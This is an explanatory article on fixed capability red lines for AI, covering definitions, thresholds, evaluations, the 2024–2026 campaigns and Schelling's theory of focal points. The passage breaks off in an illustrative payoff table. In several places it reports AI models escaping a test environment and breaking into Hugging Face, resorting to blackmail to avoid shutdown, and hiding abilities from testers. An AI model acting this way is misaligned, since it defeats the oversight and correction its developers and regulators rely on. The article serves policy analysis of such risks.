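# Fixed capability red lines for AI: why arbitrary limits attract political agreement

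## What is a capability red line?

A capability red line is a fixed limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be able to do. It marks an ability as too dangerous for any system to have, whatever safeguards are in place. People propose such limits mainly for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains one of these models on a very large amount of data, and the same model can then write, program, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. Engineers don't program these abilities individually. The model acquires them in training, and the company learns by testing how far each one goes.

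In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five such lines. The first in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...".

The words "able to" make the scientists' sentence a limit on ability. Read literally, it rules out a system that could copy itself unaided, even if that system has never tried. If the rule forbade only the act of self-copying, an inspector could enforce it by looking for stray copies. Engineers copy models from one server to another all the time, and the phrase "approval and assistance" means that a system that needs them to do it is still permitted. The scientists also counted creating a new AI system of similar or greater ability, so a model that could train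 its own successor alone would break the rule too.

The other four lines cover seeking power, helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators. They don't all limit the same kind of thing. The line on power limits what a system does. It should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The line on cyberattacks limits an ability, but it also depends on a result, because only attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm count. In much of the wider argument about AI red lines, people also use one term for quite different kinds of rules.

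### Limits on use, capability, outcome and input

Take a single danger, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Lawmakers could write at least four different rules against it.

A limit on use forbids people from doing certain things with a system, such as designing a pathogen, regardless of how well the system could do them. Bans on mass surveillance are also use limits. The same face-recognition software can check passports at a border and track a crowd at a protest, and a use limit can forbid the tracking without banning the software.

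A capability red line limits what an AI system is able to do. The system must not be able to give a prohibited kind of help, no matter who asks or why. The Beijing red line on self-copying is one example.

An outcome limit sets a maximum amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, and the developer is responsible if an attack exceeds it. Regulators can also apply an outcome limit in advance, to predicted harm. For example, a rule might forbid the release of any system that adds more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Specialists call this limit on the probability and severity of harm a risk threshold.

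A limit on input caps what goes into making the system, usually training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations a company's computers perform while they train the model. A limit on training computation is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion). Passing that threshold brings extra duties but no ban.

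The kind of limit a government picks determines when it can step in. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sorted the AI prohibitions they found in laws, guidance and strategy documents outside the United States and China. They counted 90 limits on use, 24 on capability and 13 on outcome. They point out that limits on use lead to policing what people do, and limits on outcome lead to incident reports and lawsuits, so enforcement of both tends to start only after something goes wrong. A limit on capability calls for testing before release, which is its main attraction. Testing is also the source of most of its difficulties, because the rule depends on having a reliable test.

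Campaigners often use a fifth word, "behaviour", which adds to the confusion. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, divides red lines into those on AI uses and those on AI behaviours, and describes the second group as "what the AI systems can do". The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise lists unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems under "behavioural red lines". But ability and behaviour are different. A tester checks an ability by telling the system to do something and seeing whether it succeeds, and checks behaviour by watching what the system does without being told to. A model could have a dangerous ability for years without using it unprompted, and a literal reading of the Beijing wording would still forbid that model.

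### Autonomous replication and weapons uplift

Two abilities come up again and again in proposals for red lines.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The system would have to get hold of its own weights (the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), find another machine powerful enough to run them, start the copy there, and then keep paying for the machine or otherwise hold on to it. A system might manage some of these steps and fail at others. The Beijing scientists put replication in the same red line as self-improvement, which is a separate ability. In the strongest form of self-improvement, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work.

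Weapons uplift is the extra help an AI system gives a person towards making a weapon, compared with what that person could do without it. A chatbot that recites a chemistry textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the textbook. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an early company policy that makes this comparison explicit, using the existing level of risk from search engines and textbooks as its baseline. Researchers measure uplift with human studies that test how much better people perform a task when they have access to the AI system.

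Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. Karnofsky treats advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon as one dangerous capability, and helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons as another. A model could have the first without the second. The baseline can also move, because a later test might compare people using the new model with people who already have last year's model.

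### Red lines and capability thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models mostly use capability thresholds, which sound like red lines but work differently. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 experts, defines a capability threshold in terms of "model capabilities and adequate mitigations". Mitigations are safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, protection against theft of the model, or restrictions on who may use it. The paper defines a red line in terms of "unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations".

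Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If that ability marks a capability threshold, the company may still release the model once it has strong enough filters and security. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a risky activity may go ahead if the model is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold but has adequate safety measures. If the same ability marks a red line, the company has to stop, however strong its safeguards are.

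With a capability threshold, much of the dispute is about the safeguards and who decides whether they are adequate. A red line applies regardless of safeguards, so the dispute is only about where the line is and whether the model has reached it. Schuett and colleagues add that a company can have several tiers of capability threshold, each with stricter demands than the last, but only one tier of red lines.

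A developer normally publishes its capability thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that also states what the company will do at each threshold. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical case: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will introduce stronger security, release controls and real-time monitoring. Karnofsky calls the "if" half of these commitments a tripwire.

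Schuett and colleagues warn that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted, and usage in the literature does vary. The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", which sounds like the strict sense. They then argue that company safety frameworks have already started to put red lines into practice, citing OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with critical cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. That promise sets a capability threshold rather than a strict red line, because the halt ends when the safeguards are ready. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses the term for proposals to trigger a large response from developers or governments at a particular threshold, which could mean a pause or something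 much milder.

Schuett and colleagues note that "capability threshold" is also ambiguous. Some practitioners use the term for the ability alone, with safeguards as the response to reaching it, while others use it for the ability and its matching safeguards together. As a result, two governments can both endorse "red lines" while one wants a ban and the other wants better filters.

Even the strict sense doesn't settle what a company must refrain from doing. The Global Call's example on self-replication would prohibit both developing and deploying AI systems that can replicate themselves, but its example on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit only deployment. Under the second rule, a company could build the model, find out what it can do and keep it in the laboratory.

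### How a test produces a score

Applying either a red line or a threshold requires a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. The testers choose a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. They give the model the tools it would need and a limited amount of computing time, and they usually repeat the test several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The score is the share of attempts, or of tasks in a larger set, that the model gets right.

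*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how often AI models completed a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 10 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6. These scores are rough because ten attempts is a small number. A model with a true success rate of 40% would complete two or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six, and six or more about as often.

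Scores of this kind usually rise gradually from one generation of models to the next because a long task is a chain of steps, and a somewhat better model fails somewhat less often at each. If a task has twenty steps and every one has to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in about 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes about 36% of the time, and at 98% about 67%. The rise can be steep, as the gap between Anthropic's two models suggests, but the arithmetic gives no point where the model goes from unable to able. Averaging over many tasks smooths the curve further. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the dangerous level is 50%, 73% or 95%.

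Karnofsky also observes that companies' early tests used much easier tasks than the dangerous abilities they were meant to detect. Answering questions about biological weapons, for example, is easier than coaching an amateur through building one. A model that fails an easy test is almost certainly safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. As a backstop, he proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that would be practical to run, though he accepts that a model could pass even these controlled tests without raising risk in the world.

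### A yes-or-no rule on a gradual scale

A model is either over a red line or not, but test scores vary by degree, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, the exact point on the scale at which the rule starts to apply. Current wording mostly puts that choice off by using adverbs instead of numbers. The Beijing scientists would ban systems that "substantially" increase someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Google's framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, used "significantly enabling", and OpenAI's used "meaningfully improved assistance". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic stated only one of its capability thresholds in quantitative terms and did not explain how it would measure that one. As late as September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described the threshold definitions in use as largely qualitative or capability-based.

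Companies have struggled to apply such wording. In explaining a rewrite of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not establish whether they had passed them. In biology, its models did well on most of the quick tests, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results were not strong enough to show that the risk was high.

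A numerical cut-off would settle which side of a red line a model is on, but it would also separate models that are practically the same. If the cut-off is 50% on some test, a model that scores 49% is lawful and one that scores 51% is forbidden. The developer of the first model then has a strong incentive to keep its score at 49%. The number may also fail to track the risk. One researcher in the interview study on automating AI research said of red lines against runaway self-improvement that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

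Critics see this as a reason to give up on fixed lines. Defenders reply that rivals can sometimes agree on an arbitrary point because it is easy for everyone to notice. Theorists call this a focal point. The reply holds for AI only if competing companies and governments would settle on the same point and could tell when somebody had gone past it.

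## Who has asked for AI red lines, and what reasons do they give?

Governments had accepted limits on some uses of AI before the campaign for capability red lines began. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. Appeals from 2024 onward were mainly about what AI systems can do. Over two years these appeals gained political weight but became less specific. Scientists who met in Beijing named five red lines, while a joint call by 20 countries in September 2026 named none.

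### Beijing and Seoul, 2024

Little has been written about red lines, and Schuett and colleagues treat the Beijing statement, which no government signed, as the most relevant source. One of its five red lines would prohibit any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four. Without this line, a system could pass tests for the other four by hiding an ability from testers.

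Governments and companies took up the subject two months later, at a summit in Seoul. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement there, in which they promised to identify thresholds of risk that developers must not cross without effective safeguards. Twenty technology organisations signed parallel voluntary commitments to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

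The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites Seoul as evidence that the major companies already accept the need for red lines. The companies made their limits conditional on safeguards, which weakens that claim. Both Seoul documents also left much of the work of setting the thresholds for later.

### The Global Call and its missing lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 individuals, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations had signed. The number of individual signatories later passed 300.

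The politicians who signed were mostly former office-holders, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Several senior people at AI companies signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Their employers are not on the list of organisations, which includes the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

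The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Their text describes dangers such as engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but it doesn't specify any red lines. The campaign lists ten examples separately, in its website's answers to common questions, and says it does not endorse any specific one.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA and was one of the two lead organisers, replied to critics on an online forum about why the statement didn't include a specific red line. He wrote that including one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team could not agree on wording, and he thought some of the proposed wordings would have done more harm than good. He believed that exact wording required a dedicated negotiation.

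The organisers dropped the word "extinction" for a similar reason. Segerie reports that it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The text refers instead to losing meaningful human control, which early signatories told the team was more concrete for policymakers. Segerie regarded loss of control as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so he thought little was lost by the change.

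The Call's breadth brought it attention. Segerie counted about 300 media mentions, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, presented the Call to the UN Security Council in the week of its launch. Segerie concluded that almost all the Council's members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. However, the remarks he quoted from China and France mainly concern weapons that kill without human intervention. A government can support limits on that use of AI without accepting any limit on what a general-purpose model can do.

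The same debate showed the drawback of a text that named no specific red line. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed his own, that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Segerie told a critic that this was not the line the campaign wanted, and agreed that some red lines were "pretty useless". Other critics saw only a generic plea for regulation, and some doubted that the website's examples were red lines at all. One predicted confusion and conflict later on, and Segerie conceded that this critic might be right because the negotiations could be painful. The organisers had postponed the hardest disagreement and had 15 months left to settle it.

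They spent part of that time on workshops, six of them in five countries within half a year. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They take this as a sign of convergence. It is weak evidence, because the campaign itself convened the meetings and because experts who agree on a subject may not agree on where to draw the line. Two experts can both list biological weapons but disagree about how much help a model may give. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which came out of one of the six meetings, treats red lines as something to refine with evidence from real incidents. Red lines revised in this way might be better founded, but they would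 be less fixed.

### The appeals of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senior officials then began to talk about limits much more directly. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

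Türk's examples are easy to understand because he used behaviour as evidence of ability, but they would be awkward to adopt as a rule. Taken literally, the line had already been crossed when he proposed it. OpenAI had confirmed an escape, and several companies had published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail.

Two weeks later, on 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where "frontier" means the most capable. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Britain, France, Japan and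 India were also missing from the first list, but it stayed open to new signatures, and within days campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

The leaders asked companies to do safety testing before release and to give independent evaluators access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not say which capabilities they meant, who would set the thresholds or how anyone would know that a model had passed one. Even if they had, crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, and nothing in the text would oblige a developer to stop.

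Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most specific proposal when the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. He urged world leaders to agree that AI should not be allowed to build biological weapons and to develop ways of verifying what models can do, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). He named a forbidden result, but it is harder to decide how far a model may help a person towards it.

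Civil-society groups tried to supply what the governments had left out. On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that organises AI safety meetings around UN events, issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The signatories want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. Their main argument is that AI already advances faster than institutions respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave another reason at a conference the next day. She said that when people leave the process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a system is pursuing the objective they intended (El Cronista, *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*).

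By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement, but no government or major AI company had. Unlike the heads of government, the signatories singled out one ability, but they did not set a cut-off. They proposed that governments turn the limits companies have already set for themselves into a common threshold verified by independent experts, though such a threshold is difficult to word. The limit is also conditional, since it applies only "until it can be done safely", so strictly speaking it is a capability threshold.

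Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, responded to the Stubb–Støre call in the same spirit. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), he directed his demand at the companies.

### What became of the 2026 deadline

The Global Call's organisers planned to meet their deadline with only the start of treaty talks by the end of 2026. States would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch them with a joint ministerial statement.

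The Stubb–Støre call came closest to the second option, but its signatories proposed only to "explore" an institution and launched no negotiations. Three days later, AI Safety Connect and its partners were still calling on governments to open talks on international thresholds.

Guterres had told reporters on 16 September that there was no time to prepare a summit for the General Assembly the following week, though he thought one would make sense "at the right moment", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, he urged UN members to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported. On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems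 and common methods of verifying risk, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named no capability limit in either reported speech.

About five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for something broader than red lines, and he wanted it in 2027. The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. A proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which is simpler and much older, has also stalled. UN bodies have debated those weapons since 2013. In September 2025 Guterres wanted a binding ban within a year, but in November 2026 he was still asking states to begin negotiating one. That month, Mark Leon Goldberg and a guest on his UN podcast discussed a recent setback to the effort.

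### Clarity, checking and a shared minimum

Supporters want clear red lines so that regulators can test whether a system would cross them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a method for drawing such lines. Regulators start with conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between the two until it is negligible. This works fairly well for self-replication, since copying is an identifiable event. It is poorly suited to power-seeking because a model that obtains more computing power to finish a harmless task has also increased its resources, and someone would have to explain why that is permitted.

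A clear line also makes it possible to demand proof of compliance. The same post would require developers to show before release that their system will stay on the right side of the line. On whether developers of today's language models could do this, its answer is "probably they cannot". Engineers often can't trace why a model produces a particular output. Users also keep finding jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety filters, so a low error rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model will stay within the line. The post proposes imposing the requirement anyway, as nuclear regulators do, and leaving developers to redesign their systems. A strict version of that rule would probably keep many current models off the market, so supporters who call red lines verifiable are partly describing what they want the industry to become.

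Supporters argue that even rivals could accept red lines because they set only a minimum. The Global Call's organisers describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that disagree about almost everything else still want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders, and the organisers point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties of the Cold War. Shared limits would also remove one motive for cutting corners, because a company or country that held back would know that its competitors had to do the same. Segerie makes this case too, but adds that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. If he is right, governments may agree only on which dangers to avoid, and would still have to negotiate the red lines.

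### What 166 experts wanted

Schuett and colleagues put the qualities that campaigners claim for red lines to a test of sorts. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 specialists to take a survey, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are their average ratings for the qualities a threshold of any kind should have:

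| A threshold should be | Average rating |
|---|---|
| verifiable by outsiders | 1.56 |
| future-proof | 1.47 |
| enforceable by governments | 1.46 |
| justified | 1.42 |
| able to account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| expressed as numbers or ranges | 0.62 |

Verifiability ranked first among the 98 statements, so campaigners and experts agree on that point. Experts cared much less about numbers, and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should include them. The high rating for "future-proof" is a bigger problem for fixed lines. The researchers used the term to mean that thresholds should be updated frequently, although they accept that some respondents may have taken it to mean robust to technological change. Frequent updating and a strong demand for justification are both hard to reconcile with a line whose value depends on nobody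 moving it.

The experts nonetheless supported having red lines, which the survey defined in the strict sense. Support averaged 1.01, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds and 0.28 for compute thresholds. The experts largely agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line (1.27), but they were lukewarm about using capability thresholds to decide on a pause (0.50). The statement about using capability thresholds this way produced the second-widest disagreement in the survey, after the one about whether to define any thresholds by training computation.

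Private-sector experts were less supportive than other respondents of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They were also less concerned about the weaknesses of existing tests. Almost nobody thought companies alone should set the thresholds, and the second most popular statement expressed concern that conflicts of interest could affect the process (1.54).

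The survey is limited evidence for red lines. It did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and its designers warn that the questions may have implied that they are. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so their agreement is weak evidence that the US and Chinese governments would accept the same line.

### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

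Laws and official guidance are a better guide than surveys to what governments will formally endorse. Schwab and colleagues counted prohibitions in texts that 20 jurisdictions had in place by the end of July 2026, and found 90 limits on use and 24 on capability. About half of the use limits are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability limits, or roughly five. The United Arab Emirates, with ten capability limits, and Australia, with six, both signed the September call and together account for two-thirds of the 24.

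None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. The researchers found one provision on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking, though both are on the Global Call's list. More than half the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach. Of those that cover detection, only 14% name a monitor other than the regulated party.

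One of the paper's authors works for The Future Society, which helped to run the Global Call. The paper presents these gaps as a reason for urgent international agreement, but they can equally be a reason for doubt. Prohibitions are most common where a country already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety rules. Capability limits have no such law to build on, so negotiators would find little national practice to copy. However, the paper does not cover national security and defence rules, which might include some limits on weapons, or the two countries whose consent matters most.

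### The two countries that did not sign

The United States has stayed out, and it seems to object to international control of AI itself more than to verification or to the idea that some weapons are off limits. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with new global governance. But a year earlier, Trump had promised the Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and had hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

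China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should be free to choose AI technologies according to their needs, and warned against blocs that force others to take sides, The Free Press Journal reported. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them, and had suspected another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She sees more agreement on safety now. Still, campaigners cite the non-proliferation treaty as proof that rivals can cooperate, while some governments whose support they need see it as an example to avoid.

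The United States and China both support one limit on AI. In 2024 their heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a limit on use, and it needs no test score or cut-off because either a person makes the decision or a machine does. A red line on AI replication or help with weapons would need both governments' support without that advantage.

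## How can an arbitrary line help rivals cooperate?

The case for arbitrary lines rests on a theory of how people coordinate when they can't, or won't, talk everything through. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, developed it during the Cold War. He was interested in adversaries who want different things but all want to avoid a disaster.

### Meeting without a plan

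Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave people puzzles that they could win only by matching each other's answers without communicating. In the best-known one, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day without having agreed on a place or time. Most respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 of 42 people said heads. Asked to tick one of sixteen identical squares, 24 of 41 ticked the one in the upper left corner, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

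Heads is no better than tails, and people chose it only because they expected others to choose it. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and found that it had to be both prominent and the only one of its kind. When he showed people a map with many houses and one crossroads, most went to the crossroads to find their partner, but when the map had one house and many crossroads, most went to the house. In one trial with a single house, the eleven people who chose it would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

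Focal points also depend on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, on a railway line that ends at Grand Central, and he accepted that this may explain their answer. Similarly, a number that every American engineer recognises might not stand out to a Chinese minister.

Two people who think of the same meeting place also need to expect each other to think of it. If a couple lose each other in a department store and the wife thinks of the lost-and-found desk, she has to expect her husband to think of it too, to expect that he expects it of her, and so on. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. People usually get close enough to this through something public. Schelling's example is a large sign in the store telling separated shoppers to meet at the information booth. The sign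 works because each shopper can see that the other could hardly have missed it. Private letters with the same instruction would not work if neither person knew the other had received one.

AI companies that privately settle on the same limit are like the couple with the letters. A joint public announcement is more like the sign, which is one reason campaigners want governments to name the lines together.

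### Bargaining when interests differ

Rivals usually care which option they end up with, so Schelling also changed the puzzles to give the players different favourites. In one version, the first player got $3 and the second got $2 if both said heads, and the reverse if both said tails. If they differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 first players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 second players, although they would have got more from tails. In another puzzle, two players each wrote down a claim to part of $100, and neither got anything if the claims came to more than $100. Thirty-six of the 40 players asked for exactly $50.

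Schelling argued that the players' need to match outweighs their disagreement. The player who prefers tails has no reason to think the other will choose it. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, in which communication is incomplete or impossible.

Schelling's clearest case is a military game. Two players command opposing armies, and each orders troops to occupy a line on a map without knowing the other's orders. If the lines overlap, the armies fight, and if they leave a gap, the armies fight over the gap. A river crosses the map, and 14 players on each side drew their line along it. The other 15 players produced 14 different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings among them, only one would have avoided a battle. Some of those lines may have been fairer than the river, but a fair line can't prevent a battle unless the other side draws it too.

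It is less obvious why governments negotiating over AI would need a focal point, since they can talk to each other. Schelling argued that there is usually a range of outcomes both sides would prefer to no deal. Each side knows the other would settle for less, so each can always press for a little more. Talks end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat, and an outcome that stands out gives both sides a reason to stop there. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and hold firm, because no other stopping point is as obvious, but one who falls back to 49% will look as if he will concede more.

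He made the same point in a 2005 interview with the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, saying that open negotiation also needs something to bring people to a common expectation. Later laboratory evidence supports this. In a 2014 experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, irrelevant details of how the bargaining problem was laid out skewed the deals people reached, even though they could communicate.

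If Schelling is right, much of the bargaining happens before negotiations begin, when people choose what to make prominent. He asked two players with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax of $25. Most split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most split it evenly, because proportion to income no longer stood out. Someone who dislikes an emerging AI limit may be able to prevent agreement in the same way, by proposing several other reasonable tests, without having to argue that the limit is wrong.

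### Why limits in war are differences of kind

Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan used it in China. The European powers had signed a protocol against it in 1925, but Schelling thought only the fear of retaliation in kind made them keep to it. He was more interested in why they used no gas at all. Armies could have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to one side. Unlike those rules, "no gas" left no questions about how much, where or in what circumstances, so each side could guess that the other would recognise it.

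Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints at length. In the Korean War the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not attack its bases in Japan. The fighting was otherwise as fierce as in the world wars. The two sides negotiated these limits mainly through their actions, which can convey only simple proposals. An army makes its position plain by stopping at a river, but not by stopping three miles short of a village.

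Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s engineers had made some small enough to use like artillery, and some strategists argued that these were just another weapon. Schelling accepted that physics no longer gave much reason to treat them differently. He thought the distinction rested on a shared expectation, "a powerful tradition that they are different". Because the size and number of nuclear weapons and the choice of targets can all vary continuously, he saw no natural stopping place between none and any number. He proposed a test in which people would win a prize if they separately wrote down the same limit on nuclear weapons. He predicted that those who chose simple limits, such as a complete ban, would match many others, and that those who specified sizes or distances would match few or none.

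Schelling thought governments could strengthen or weaken such a distinction. A country that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons could weaken it by using nuclear explosives for ordinary earth-moving, while negotiating a test ban could strengthen it even if the talks produced nothing. He also warned that the inhibition might not survive the first use of nuclear weapons, because everyone's expectations would change at once. But he thought there were limits to what expectations could do. Some people held that any shooting between regular Soviet and American troops would automatically become a general war, and he doubted that even a strong belief in this could have made it true.

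The political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) disputed that adversaries read each other this well, arguing that Schelling's ideas about sending messages by force were badly wrong. Schelling's theory implied that if the United States destroyed a quarter of Hanoi, North Vietnam would understand that the United States could destroy the rest but did not want to. The blog said that neither the message nor the government receiving it is so unambiguous. This objection is strongest against messages that depend on degree, such as using the amount of bombing to show the amount of resolve. It is weaker against a rule like "no gas", which leaves little to interpret, but even a simple line fails if one side reads it as a ban and the other as a promise to take care.

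*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, applies the theory of focal points to AI policy. Its example of a focal policy is "Shut it all down", the position of a research institute that wants to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. People can repeat the slogan without changing its meaning. But a ban on training models above some amount of computation has what the post calls a free variable, because anyone can ask why the limit shouldn't be a little higher. A commenter thought the post had the order wrong, since ideas tend to spread first and people then start coordinating around them without much reflection.

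According to the post, even a number can become a focal point once it is famous enough. Schelling's example was the thirty-eighth parallel, the line of latitude on which the fighting in Korea settled. It followed no river or mountain range, but it was on everybody's map and the two sides had used it before. A number with no history lacks this advantage. By Schelling's standard, "no copying without human approval" resembles "no gas", while "no substantial help with weapons" resembles "some gas".

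### A worked example with three limits

A small game can help measure the benefit of an arbitrary line. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from any study. Two AI developers, A and B, each choose a limit of 40, 50 or 60, the highest score that any of their models may reach on a test of some dangerous ability. If they choose the same limit, each gets 10. If they choose different limits, both do worse because customers and regulators have no common standard to rely on. The developer with the higher limit then gets 6 and the other gets 2. In each pair of payoffs, A's comes first.

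| | B chooses 40 | B chooses 50 | B chooses 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 40** | 10, 10 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
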